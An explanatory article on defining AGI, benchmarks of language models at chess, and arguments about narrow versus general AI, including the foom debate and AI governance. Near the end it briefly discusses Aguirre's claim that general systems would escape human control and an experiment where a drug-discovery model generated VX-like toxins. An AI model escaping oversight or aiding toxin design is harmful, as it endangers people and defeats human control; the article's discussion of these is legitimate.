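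*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, followed in October 2025. It defines AGI as AI with at least the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides these into ten abilities taken from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. They include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and the storage of long-term memories. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent, with almost nothing for storing long-term memories.

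This shows where a system is weak. A chess engine would score close to zero because it cannot take most of the tests. The total is less informative, because the equal weights are a choice and a system that could never form a lasting memory might still reach 90 per cent. In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a similar scheme that would compare systems with a broad sample of adults on each of ten cognitive abilities instead of relying on one overall label.

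Others say that AGI already exists. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that prominent computer scientists have taken this view of large language models. Four researchers at the University of California, San Diego, made the case in Nature in February 2026, arguing that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every field, since no individual person has either, and that it does not require a human way of thinking. The same models would not qualify under a definition that demands reliable performance across all ten of Hendrycks's abilities.

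Differences in how people define AGI also affect forecasts. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, uses AGI for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including the ability to make major discoveries. He has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

Legg separates two stages. Minimal AGI can do the kinds of cognitive task that people can typically do, while full AGI covers everything human minds can achieve, including the work of exceptional scientists and artists. Few people could have discovered general relativity, so a system could reach Legg's minimal AGI and still fail Hassabis's test. Hassabis's definition of AGI is closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI, so a date for AGI in Hassabis's sense and a date for minimal AGI are forecasts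 of different events.

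## How general language models play chess

The researchers who say AGI already exists are referring to large language models, neural networks trained mainly to predict text and then used for many tasks. Nobody designed these models for chess, but their training text contains a lot of it. Even so, in a test published in October 2026, the best of three leading models was rated about 270 points below the median FIDE Master, a title two steps below grandmaster.

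### Predicting the next move

Players record a chess game as a line of text, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", so a model trained to continue text can also continue a game. In 2023 people discovered that one of OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, did this surprisingly well. It beat Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who plays casually, whereas GPT-4 could not finish a game against him without making illegal moves. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) repeats an estimate that GPT-3.5 Turbo had a rating of about 1750.

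Willison (2024) traces this skill to the training data. OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-4's data included chess games, but only those of players rated 1800 or higher, and a model that continues such records will tend to play like those players. Willison also describes experiments in which a model played much better after seeing three examples. Having it repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next one also helped. A game record doesn't show where the pieces are, so the model has to work out the position from the moves, and it may choose an illegal move if it gets this wrong.

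### LLM Chess

In 2024 Saplin tested chat models against a program that picks legal moves at random. On each turn a model could ask to see the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. A model that made three mistakes in one turn lost the game. Each model played 30 games, and no model won any. Stockfish won every game against the same opponent, and the random program, playing White, beat a copy of itself 10.5 per cent of the time.

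Results improved in 2025 with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *LLM Chess* (2025) found that these models did clearly better than others, though many leading models still had trouble finishing games or winning consistently. Saplin then added a chess engine, Komodo Dragon, whose skill levels have chess.com ratings. Saplin wrote in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that by September 2025 GPT-5 could beat an average chess.com player.

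The engine's known ratings make it possible to rate the models. If a model scores a share s of the points against an opponent rated R, the Elo formula gives it a rating of

R + 400 × log10(s/(1 − s)).

A model that scores 30 per cent against a level rated 1000 would get a rating of 1000 − 147 = 853. When a model plays several opponents, LLM Chess uses the rating that makes its combined results most probable. The formula gives no finite rating for a model that wins or loses every game, so the leaderboard does not rate it.

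### Kaggle Game Arena

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine learning competitions, opened Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess tournament for eight language models. The models received the game as text and could not use tools such as chess engines. Nobody checked their moves before they played them. According to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, it was a knockout in which the first model to score 2½ points in a match of up to four games advanced.

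OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final. One game from that match, printed in The Spectator, followed a well-known opening for ten moves. Grok 4's bishop then attacked o3's queen along a diagonal. Instead of moving the queen, o3 put a bishop behind it and lost the queen. Four moves later, Grok 4 moved its own queen to a square where a knight could attack queen and king at once, and lost the queen too. The Spectator's columnist supposes that the models repeat openings from memory and go wrong later. Even so, most games in the tournament ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves, a large improvement on earlier years.

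A knockout with such short matches is a poor measure of strength. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* therefore promised a separate leaderboard based on more than a hundred matches between every pair of models. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* quotes the organisers as saying they ran at least 40 per pair. The list gave o3 an estimated human rating of 1686 and Grok 4 a rating of 1395, so o3 would be expected to score 84 per cent against Grok 4.

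By February 2026 two newer models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, led the chess leaderboard, according to *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026). Kelly works at Google DeepMind, which makes both models and helped set up the arena. Kelly says that the models' written reasoning discusses pawn structure, king safety and how freely the pieces can move, and that they rely on pattern recognition in a way that mirrors human play. The arena also added poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles played in conversation, and the same two models led the Werewolf leaderboard.

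### One model with two ratings

In July 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating, only 1149, on ChessBench, a leaderboard run by the machine learning engineer Benjamin Brumfield. The figure comes from *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of the results that the language model Claude wrote for a blog post, *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (2026). Three months later, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rated the same model at 2201. If both ratings were on the same scale, a player rated 1149 would score about one point in 430 games against a player rated 2201.

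Illegal moves are one possible cause of the difference. ChessBench measures them with a number it calls coherence:

coherence = (share of moves that are legal) × (share of games with no illegal move).

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a coherence of 0.810. Neither share can exceed 1, so at most 19 per cent of its games contained an illegal move. If each of those games counted as a loss, the effect on its rating would depend on its opponents. Against an equal opponent, its score would fall from 50 to 40.5 per cent, lowering its rating by 67 points. Against very weak opponents the drop would be much larger, because a model that forfeits 19 per cent of its games can score at most 81 per cent, which limits its rating to about 250 points above theirs. Forfeits could therefore account for a gap of a thousand points only if the opponents were weak.

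Legality also doesn't determine the order of the models. GPT-5.4 had the best coherence, 0.915, but was fourth by rating with 1029.

In ChessBench, giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised the share of its moves that were legal from 8 to 73 per cent. LLM Chess offers every model such a list and another try after a mistake, so its ratings should suffer less from illegal moves. Saplin had worried that the list might turn the game into an exercise in following instructions. Claude Opus seems to have had trouble even with that, since 27 per cent of its moves were still illegal and picking from a list requires no knowledge of the board.

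The rating scales also differ. LLM Chess ties its ratings to chess.com, while Bhaskar and colleagues used the Lichess scale. They had each model play 32 games against eight engine opponents rated from 1978 to 2865, and they ran the general models at a high reasoning setting, which allows more computation per move. They did not run more games because those with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol often cost more than $15 each.

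| Model | Rating | First moves without a mistake, ordinary positions | Mistakes in 40 moves at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 89.0% | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 86.8% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 73.6% | 10.6 |

A mistake here is a move that, by Stockfish's evaluation, lowers the player's expected score by at least ten percentage points. As the last column shows, a model can choose an acceptable move in almost nine positions out of ten and still play below master level, because a strong opponent needs only one or two mistakes to win.

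With 32 games, each rating has a margin of error of very roughly 170 points either way, so the order of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol is uncertain. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, newer models available by mid-October, so the best general models may now play better than those in the table.

*Chess Puzzles*, a quicker test from the research institute Epoch AI, uses 100 computer-generated positions that appear nowhere else, so a model cannot recall the answers. Epoch AI thinks chess has little broader significance but finds the puzzles useful for measuring planning and spatial reasoning.

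### Transformers trained on chess alone

Large language models are transformers, but a transformer can play much better chess than they do. The "searchless" network of Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind is a transformer with up to 270 million parameters, tiny by the standards of language models. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind develops grandmaster level chess AI with language model architecture*, they collected 10 million games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position, which produced about 15 billion training examples. The network predicts these estimates and plays the legal move with the highest prediction.

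The network reached a grandmaster's rating against humans on Lichess, but it is a narrow system that cannot answer a question in words. It learned to judge positions from Stockfish, which used search to evaluate them, so search still contributed to its strength.

*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* describes a similar result. A version of Llama, Meta's open language model, was trained on chess games and reached an estimated rating of 2630 in games against Stockfish at reduced strength, compared with 2682 for DeepMind's network in the same test. GPT-2, an older language model that other researchers had trained on chess, lost every game against Stockfish's lowest level by repeatedly making illegal moves. General models are held back because they have had much less training on chess and their developers also want them to do everything else, not because of the type of network they use.

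### Queen

Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton University released Queen in October 2026. They wanted a program that could play strong chess moves and explain them in words. Queen combines a 240-million-parameter network from Leela Chess Zero with SmolLM3, a small general language model with almost no chess training. Added layers let the language model use the chess network's internal numbers for the position as it produces each word.

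Neither half could use the other at first, so the training had several stages:

1. The language model answered questions about a position, beginning with which piece stands on a given square and ending with which pieces would attack a square after a sequence of up to eight moves. Only the added layers and some new symbols for squares and pieces changed. At the end it answered 96 per cent of the hardest kind correctly.
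2. It then learned the form of an explanation from about 8,400 examples by GPT-5.6-Sol. At this point Queen was rated 1782.
3. In each of seven further rounds, it suggested three moves in a position and explained the three positions that followed. Another language model combined these into one explanation of the original position. If Stockfish agreed that the new line of play was better than the old one, the explanation became training material.

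The third stage resembles AlphaZero's training, except that each search produces a piece of text. This stage raised Queen's rating from 1782 to 2697, close to grandmasters' median Lichess rating of 2730. The rating dropped by 105 points in one round, which is within the margin of error for 32 games.

Queen's lead of about 500 points over Gemini 3.1 Pro is too large to be luck. How it would rank among human players is less certain, because all its opponents were engines, and the network of Ruoss and colleagues had earned very different ratings against humans and against programs. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) also objects that the researchers set the rating scale using Leela networks, the same family as the network inside Queen. But an error in the scale would affect all the ratings, so it could not easily explain the gap between Queen and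 the general models.

According to Novaknown, the paper gives the Leela network alone a rating of 2987, which is 290 points above Queen's. The language model therefore adds explanations but somewhat weakens play. Queen also often departs from the network's top-ranked move. In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, it chose that move 46 per cent of the time and one outside the network's top five 15 per cent of the time.

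Without the network, the language model scored 514. Bhaskar and colleagues ran that test after the second stage, when the complete system was rated 1782, so 1782 is the rating to compare it with. Novaknown instead subtracts 514 from 2697 and concludes that removing the engine lowers Queen's rating by 2,183 points. The 514 is also a poor measure of the model's strength, because the model lost all 32 games. Another chess language model, C1-4B, received the same number for the same reason. If no games were drawn, a player rated 1500 would have about an even chance of losing all 32 to those opponents.

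The puzzle results are better evidence that Queen's language model needs the network, and they show that it also needs the first-stage training to interpret the network. After the second stage, the complete system avoided a mistake on its first move in 73.9 per cent of tactical puzzles. The figure was 9.7 per cent for a version that received a written list of the pieces instead of using the network, and 1.3 per cent for a version that kept the network but skipped the first-stage questions.

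Queen's explanations are weaker than its moves. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5.6-Sol gave them 2.76 for the correct use of chess ideas and gave its own explanations 3.61. GPT-5.6-Sol was grading a competitor, and no human players took part, but Bhaskar and colleagues themselves say that Queen can describe tactical patterns that are not on the board. A program can find a good move and give a false account of it. Kelly's evidence from Gemini's written reasoning calls for the same caution, because sensible remarks about king safety do not show how the model chose its move.

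### Calling an engine and writing one

A general model with access to a computer could also reach superhuman strength without playing well itself, by sending each position to Stockfish and playing the move it returns. The combination would play about as well as Stockfish, but its rating would be evidence only that the model can operate a chess program. Game Arena excludes tools so that its results reflect the model's own computation. Queen falls between unaided play and copying an engine. It chooses its own moves without search, but relies on a chess engine's network to process the board.

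Writing an engine is a third ability. A model that plays badly may still be able to program alpha-beta search, just as many human programmers have written engines that beat them. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, tested this kind of skill by giving each of nine language models one hour to write a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Each model started with a skeleton program that only gathers resources, the code of three demonstration programs, and two standard libraries. It could compile its program, play practice games and read their records, but it had no internet access.

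Each model wrote five StarCraft programs, and each program played 18 games against each of 13 opponents, ten of them competitive programs written by people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best overall, but it won only about 19 of its 270 games (7 per cent) against the three strongest human-written programs, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. An hour is very little time to write such a program, so the result does not show what the models could do in a week. A basic chess engine is also much simpler than a StarCraft program, and a model might do far better at writing one.

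The scores had little to do with the models' general capability. Their rank correlation with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, was only 0.26. General models were already solving mathematical problems that had defeated experts. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, that an internal Claude model had found the core of a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture in computer science. Bhaskar and colleagues, who did not test that model, found in the same month that leading general models were still below master level at chess.

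The best predictor of a model's StarSkirmish score was how often it practised against the seven strongest opponents. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon began playing them early in the hour, while their own programs were still losing. Claude Fable 5.1 practised almost entirely against weaker programs and still won 37 per cent of its games, about as many as Gemini 4 Argon. The pattern comes from only nine models, and it may arise because models that program better also choose harder practice. McPheeters did not test whether making a weaker model practise this way would improve its program.

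## What the narrow-versus-general distinction has been used to argue

Language models handle many kinds of task but play chess below master level, while Stockfish plays chess far better than any human but can do nothing else. People have used contrasts like this to support conflicting claims about how fast AI is progressing, how far it can go, and which kinds of AI to build.

### Why a victory in one game might mean little

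The simplest argument is that winning at chess or Go is little evidence of progress towards general intelligence, because a game program cannot apply what it learns to new kinds of task, as a generally intelligent system can.

In *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Rathi (2022) makes a typical argument, calling AlphaGo narrow because it could not use its skill in a similar game. Rathi also calls AlphaZero narrow, although its method worked for three games, because it relied on millions of self-play games instead of generalising. On this view, an AGI that had learned chess should be able to apply some of that expertise to shogi.

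The psychologist Gary Marcus makes the same point in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He observes that a person who plays Go can say whether a position is symmetrical or whether Black has more stones than White, and can try to lose on purpose, while AlphaZero could do none of this. The economist Robin Hanson adds that computers have long had superhuman tools, such as programs that sort lists or fit statistical models. Many of these work across a wide range of fields, yet together they came nowhere near general AI.

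Some people have read too much into games. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Open Philanthropy, 2016; now Coefficient Giving) suggests that a hypothesis about solving chess may have encouraged some of the early optimism about human-level AI. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) cites an article that described AlphaGo Zero as having become "smart and self-aware". But enthusiasm for AI has not always depended on this mistake. According to the 2016 review, the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercially useful expert systems, and few people then expected human-level AI soon.

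The best reply is that a program differs from the method that produced it. A trained Go network may be useless for anything but Go, even if its designers can use the same method on many other problems. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) makes this distinction. It classes Deep Blue as narrow but calls AlphaGo Zero's abilities "potentially generalizable", though it places AlphaZero a long way from AGI.

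Events have supported the argument for individual programs. No game-playing network has become a general system, and the models people now call general were built by training on text prediction. Whether the methods carry over to other problems is a separate question, and AlphaGo Zero prompted the best-known debate about it.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In 2008 Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, on whether a single AI system could improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson expected AI to advance through the work of many companies, each contributing specialised components and knowledge of its own field. Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could matter much more.

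Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the program as evidence for his side, for three reasons:

- Go players had accumulated knowledge for centuries. AlphaGo Zero used none of it and played better than the versions that did, whereas Hanson expected such knowledge to be a major obstacle to rapid progress.
- One laboratory built the program with a simple design and did not need a market of specialised suppliers.
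- In about two years, computer Go went from never having seriously threatened a professional to far surpassing all of them, although no program had redesigned itself.

Yudkowsky agreed that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system well suited to self-play. But he argued that if even generally intelligent machines were going to progress slowly and separately in each field, a machine without general intelligence should not have advanced this fast. He also admitted that he had lost money betting against AlphaGo progressing so quickly, so he had not foreseen the evidence he was using.

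Hanson replied that the debate was about systems whose abilities were as broad as the world economy. He argued that a Go program is only about as broad as an ordinary software product, and that small teams often make big advances in a single product. He accepted that AlphaGo Zero was a new general tool, but said that most useful software combines such tools in complicated ways, and that one more tool did not show that the complications would disappear. He said that a dataset of software projects could persuade him if it showed that some kinds of AI advance in unusually large and general steps.

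Hanson was right that one program's success at one game could not settle this. DeepMind's lead in Go was also short. By May 2018 Facebook had released ELF OpenGo, which used DeepMind's method and had beaten professionals.

Language models have since provided more relevant evidence. Developers train one fairly simple kind of network on more data with more computing power, and get a system that works in many fields. This is closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to Hanson's view that broad ability would come from combining specialised parts. Yudkowsky later said that reality had gone further in this direction than he had argued in the debate, and that systems might reach very high levels of ability without the self-improvement he had once thought necessary. Events have so far favoured Hanson on the other main question, whether one system would get far ahead of all the others, since several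 companies have models of similar strength.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning, argues more broadly in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) that methods carry over from games. Researchers can improve a program quickly by building in what they know about a task, but he argues that these gains eventually level off. Search and learning keep improving with more computation, which is getting exponentially cheaper, so they work better in the long run.

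Sutton's first example is chess, where massive search beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, with self-play as well as search. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs containing knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in methods for making discoveries rather than the discoveries people have already made.

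Deep Blue is a weaker example than Sutton suggests, because its designers combined massive search with about 8,000 evaluation features and set most of the weights by hand. Stockfish fits his account better. It could beat every human with a handmade evaluation, but a learned one performed better, and the developers eventually deleted the handmade code.

Cheaper computation is also only part of the explanation for progress in games. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) cites a 2013 study by Katja Grace of six areas, including chess and Go. She estimated that better algorithms had contributed between 50 and 100 per cent as much as better hardware. Sutton can accept this result, because alpha-beta search and Monte Carlo tree search are fairly general algorithms. But the result counts against the stronger view that researchers need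 only wait for faster computers.

The same paper describes a regularity in both games and language models. In a 2021 study of AlphaZero-style programs, Andy Jones found that computation during training could be traded for computation during play at a predictable rate, so a program with less training could match a better-trained one by searching more. Language models also tend to improve predictably when they use more computation on a problem, for example by writing many attempts at a piece of code.

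A more direct case of transfer came in July 2024, when DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm to search for mathematical proofs. Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language. The task then resembled a game, since every step followed exact rules and a computer could check the proof.

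### How much AlphaZero had built in

Marcus disputes the premise that programs like AlphaZero learned from nothing. DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, or from a blank slate. Marcus separates the possible sources of an ability with the formula

cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

where a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing information, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. For a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be close to zero.

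AlphaGo Zero did not meet this standard. Its programmers built in not only the rules and the board but also the tree search, a network suited to the grid and a procedure for using the board's symmetries. Marcus points out that people, not the program, decided to leave that procedure out for chess.

DeepMind's earlier Atari program was much closer to a blank slate than AlphaGo. It received only the pixels on the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves, and it had no tree search. Marcus suspected that it would have failed at Go, and inferred that AlphaGo owed part of its success to its extra structure.

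Marcus therefore argued that AlphaZero's mechanisms are probably enough for two-player games with no chance or hidden information, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. He thought they might not be enough for Diplomacy, in which players form alliances, or charades, which requires acting. He listed ten things that a general AI might need from the start, including representations of objects and of cause and effect. In a debate with Marcus in October 2017, Yann LeCun said that none of the ten had to be built in.

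Marcus had no evidence that DeepMind had tried its Atari program on Go, so that comparison is partly speculation. His account of what was built into AlphaGo Zero is accurate, however, and it allows several of his expectations to be checked against later systems:

| What Marcus expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| One system for both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either existing system | MuZero learned both kinds of game without using the rules in its search, but kept the built-in tree search |
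| Games that involve alliances would need different machinery | Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy well in 2022 by combining a language model with a separate planning component |
| Understanding language would probably need built-in operations on grammatical trees | Language models handle grammar well without them |

The last result damages Marcus's position most, because he and other nativists (people who think much of the mind is innate) drew their strongest arguments from language. However, language models learn from far more words than any child hears. Shah and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in computer vision. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions than convolutional networks, and they outperformed them at recognising images only after training on far more than the million images in a standard dataset.

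Both cases suggest that built-in structure reduces the experience a system needs, and that enough experience can replace some of that structure. If so, Sutton better explains which methods work best when data and computation are plentiful. Marcus's argument is stronger for tasks in which experience is scarce or dangerous. His example is a young ibex on a cliff, which cannot learn to climb through repeated falls.

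### Go as a yardstick for forecasts

After Deep Blue's victory, many people regarded Go as the next major test of AI. Go was useful for forecasting only if experts could judge how far programs were from beating the best players, and if that distance was related to broader progress in AI.

The astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times in 1997 that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, guessed ten years. That year the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that programs had been gaining about one amateur rank a year and at this rate might beat the world champion in about a decade.

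Forecasts about chess had a mixed record too. In HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, the chess master David Levy recalls betting £500 in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet, and later predicted that a program would first beat the world champion in a match in 1997.

| Forecast | Made in | Predicted date | Actual date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon on chess | 1957 | by 1967 | 1997 | about 30 years too early |
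| Levy on chess | 1980s | 1997 | 1997 | none |
| Hut on Go | 1997 | about 2097 or later | 2016 | at least 80 years too late |
| Coulom on Go | 2014 | about 2024 | 2016 | about 8 years too late |
| Bostrom on Go | 2014 | about 2024 | 2016 | about 8 years too late |

The table dates Go to the match against Lee Sedol. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* also records the victory over Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. Using that date would change each Go error by only a year.

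These are forecasts that people happened to remember, so they do not show what a typical expert believed. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) knew of no rigorous survey about computer Go. He and others had publicly called Coulom too pessimistic before the news of AlphaGo's first win over a professional. Game researchers at a meeting about a year earlier had also generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. The claim that experts as a group expected Go to take another decade is therefore an exaggeration.

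Bostrom's forecast assumed that programs would keep improving at the same rate, but the rate changed when DeepMind put far more resources into the problem. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, attribute DeepMind's victory to both money and a new algorithm, since DeepMind had to convince a Google executive that winning a Go match was worth many millions of dollars. Extending a trend in results therefore also involves predicting how much effort people will put in.

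The second assumption has held up worse than the first. Shah and colleagues cite three surveys that asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

The forecast moved by one year between the first two surveys, when AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero appeared, and by thirteen years between the last two, when ChatGPT appeared. The surveys do not show what caused the change, but researchers seem to have learned more about general AI from a general system of modest ability than from several superhuman game players.

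There is also no simple rule for correcting other forecasts based on these errors, because Simon was far too optimistic about chess and Hut was far too pessimistic about Go. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed a database of 95 predictions about AI, which Shah and colleagues also cite, and found that experts contradicted one another and that their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts.

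### Whether human ability is a ceiling

Shah and colleagues use games for another purpose, to argue that AI will not stop improving when it matches the most capable humans. They support this "no human ceiling" assumption with three claims:

1. AI systems are already superhuman at several tasks, including chess, Go, shogi and predicting the shapes of proteins.
2. AI systems are becoming more general, so superhuman ability should spread to more tasks.
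3. The researchers looked for a reason in principle why progress would stop at the human level and found none.

This matters for safety because people have trouble checking the work of a system much more capable than they are. DeepMind therefore plans to use AI as well as people to supervise AI.

For chess, the paper compares an engine's rating of 3643 with Magnus Carlsen's highest rating of 2882, and gives the engine an expected win rate of 98.8 per cent. That figure is an expected score, not a win rate, and the two ratings come from different pools, so the gap between them is not a valid measure of the difference in strength. The claim that engines are superhuman does not depend on this calculation.

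One clear case of superhuman play is enough to refute the idea that human ability limits machines at every task. It is harder to extend this finding to other tasks, because games have exact outcomes and allow almost unlimited practice. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect AI to improve itself much more slowly at tasks that require data from the physical world than at chess or Go.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also give the main reply to arguments from superhuman chess. They put the chance that AI will do nearly all human work at human cost or less by 2043 at 0.4 per cent. They have no doubt that AlphaZero is superhuman, and would bet their life savings that it could win 100 games against all the world's grandmasters together before losing one. But they argue that "superintelligence is not omnipotence", and point to how familiar AlphaZero's chess looks:

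- It rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries.
- Its network computed quantities similar to human concepts, such as king safety, and valued the pieces much as chess books do.
- Experts can usually explain why its moves are reasonable, though they may need to play out a few variations first.
- The accuracy of play in world championship matches did not suddenly jump after strong engines appeared.

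They think the main lessons for human players were to push the pawn in front of the king's rook a little more often and to be less afraid of sacrificing pawns to restrict the opponent's pieces. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) also mentions the pawn advances as an anecdotal sign of AlphaZero's influence, and predicts that AlphaZero's style will seem less alien as players learn from it.

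*Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) gives engines more credit, saying that they challenge long-held theories about openings and strategy. It also finds that engine evaluations often have little practical value for people, because a position may be good only for a player who can find a precise series of best moves. Human chess may therefore have changed little because people cannot play as engines do, even where engines have gone well beyond human theory. The 243-move endgame win, which nobody has explained, shows that perfect play can be much less familiar to people than AlphaZero's.

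Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's other main point is that a superhuman player can lose if it starts at a large enough disadvantage. They put AlphaZero at about 3500 Elo and the value of a pawn at about 200 points. On that basis, removing AlphaZero's queen would lower its effective strength by about 2,000 points to 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it easily.

The rule behind this calculation is unreliable. A knight is worth about three pawns, so by this rule an engine rated 3500 should still play at about 2900 without one, and score about 91 per cent against a 2500-rated grandmaster. But when Komodo played David Smerdon without one of its knights, it lost 5–1. The rule seems to greatly underestimate the value of a knight, which makes the conclusion about the queen more plausible.

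The two positions are compatible, because an ability can be far above the human level and still have limits. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders correctly say that a superintelligent system would have to obey the laws of physics and would need experiments to design a fusion power plant, but neither point shows how far above human ability the limits lie. A system can also beat people with moves they understand. AlphaZero beats grandmasters from an equal start by doing mostly recognisable things more accurately. If chess is a guide, what an AI system starts with may matter more to the outcome than whether people can understand its plans.

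### Keeping narrow systems and giving up general ones

Some people conclude that society should build powerful specialised systems and avoid general ones. The fullest case for this is *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI. Aguirre defines AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the highest human level. He argues that systems with all three could replace people entirely and would escape human control. He thinks most of AI's benefits, for example in medicine, science and education, could come from "Tool AI", which may be extremely capable but does not combine all three.

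Tool AI is a wider category than narrow AI. Stockfish qualifies easily because it has no generality, but so could a fairly general system that acts only under close human supervision. To keep developers from combining all three properties, Aguirre proposes four measures:

- Governments would require companies to measure and report the computation they use to train and run AI.
- The law would set hard caps on that computation, and security features in the chips would help enforce them.
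- Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, meaning liable even if they had not been careless. More limited systems would have some protection from this liability.
- Safety requirements would become stricter as systems became more capable and dangerous.

He considers this enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware.

In a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that very advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a limited task, rather than a single general agent. Some services would design and test new ones, and together, all the services could do as wide a range of work as an AGI. Aguirre wants laws to keep AI from becoming too general and autonomous, while Drexler mainly argues that engineers can get general capability without building a unified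 agent with its own long-term goals.

The European Union allows general systems but uses generality to decide which rules apply. Its 2024 AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. Developers of these models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. They have extra duties if a model poses systemic risks, which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. Narrow systems face strict rules only in certain uses, such as hiring.

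"Significant generality" is vague, so in 2025 the European Commission published a rough test. A model is likely to count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. A test based on computation alone would have included AlphaGo Zero, which can only play Go but took more than 10^23 operations to train, by OpenAI's 2018 estimate. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that people disagree about how much generality is desirable, and that this is partly a social and political question. A better technical test could therefore measure how general a model is without settling that disagreement.

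One objection to all these approaches is that general models take over tasks that once needed specialised systems. Shah and colleagues trace a trend from Deep Blue to language models that can translate, write code and solve mathematical problems without special training for each task. If general models do these jobs better, people would lose more each year by giving them up. A program that chooses the right specialised tool for each job would also be more general than any of the tools, so a large enough collection of Drexler's services could start to resemble the kind of system Aguirre wants to prevent.

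Chess shows that the takeover is not inevitable. Nearly thirty years after Deep Blue, specialised engines are still far stronger than general models, and Queen needed an engine's network to approach grandmaster strength. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that even a human-level AGI might use specialised design software rather than work everything out itself. But the most valuable work rarely has fixed rules and an exact score. Companies have continued to build more general models, and no government has adopted Aguirre's caps.

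The other main objection is that specialised systems can be dangerous too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider a future in which narrow AI makes viruses easier to manipulate, and someone then deliberately causes a pandemic far worse than COVID-19. Aguirre accepts that Tool AI would need careful management, but thinks governments could handle its risks much as they handle those of other powerful technologies.

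There is evidence that a narrow system can be used to cause harm. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported an experiment with a program that their company used to look for new medicines. The program normally penalised toxicity, and they changed it to reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers did not make any of the molecules, so the experiment does not show how many would have worked. The program did only one kind of task, so a law that covered only general-purpose models would not have applied to it.
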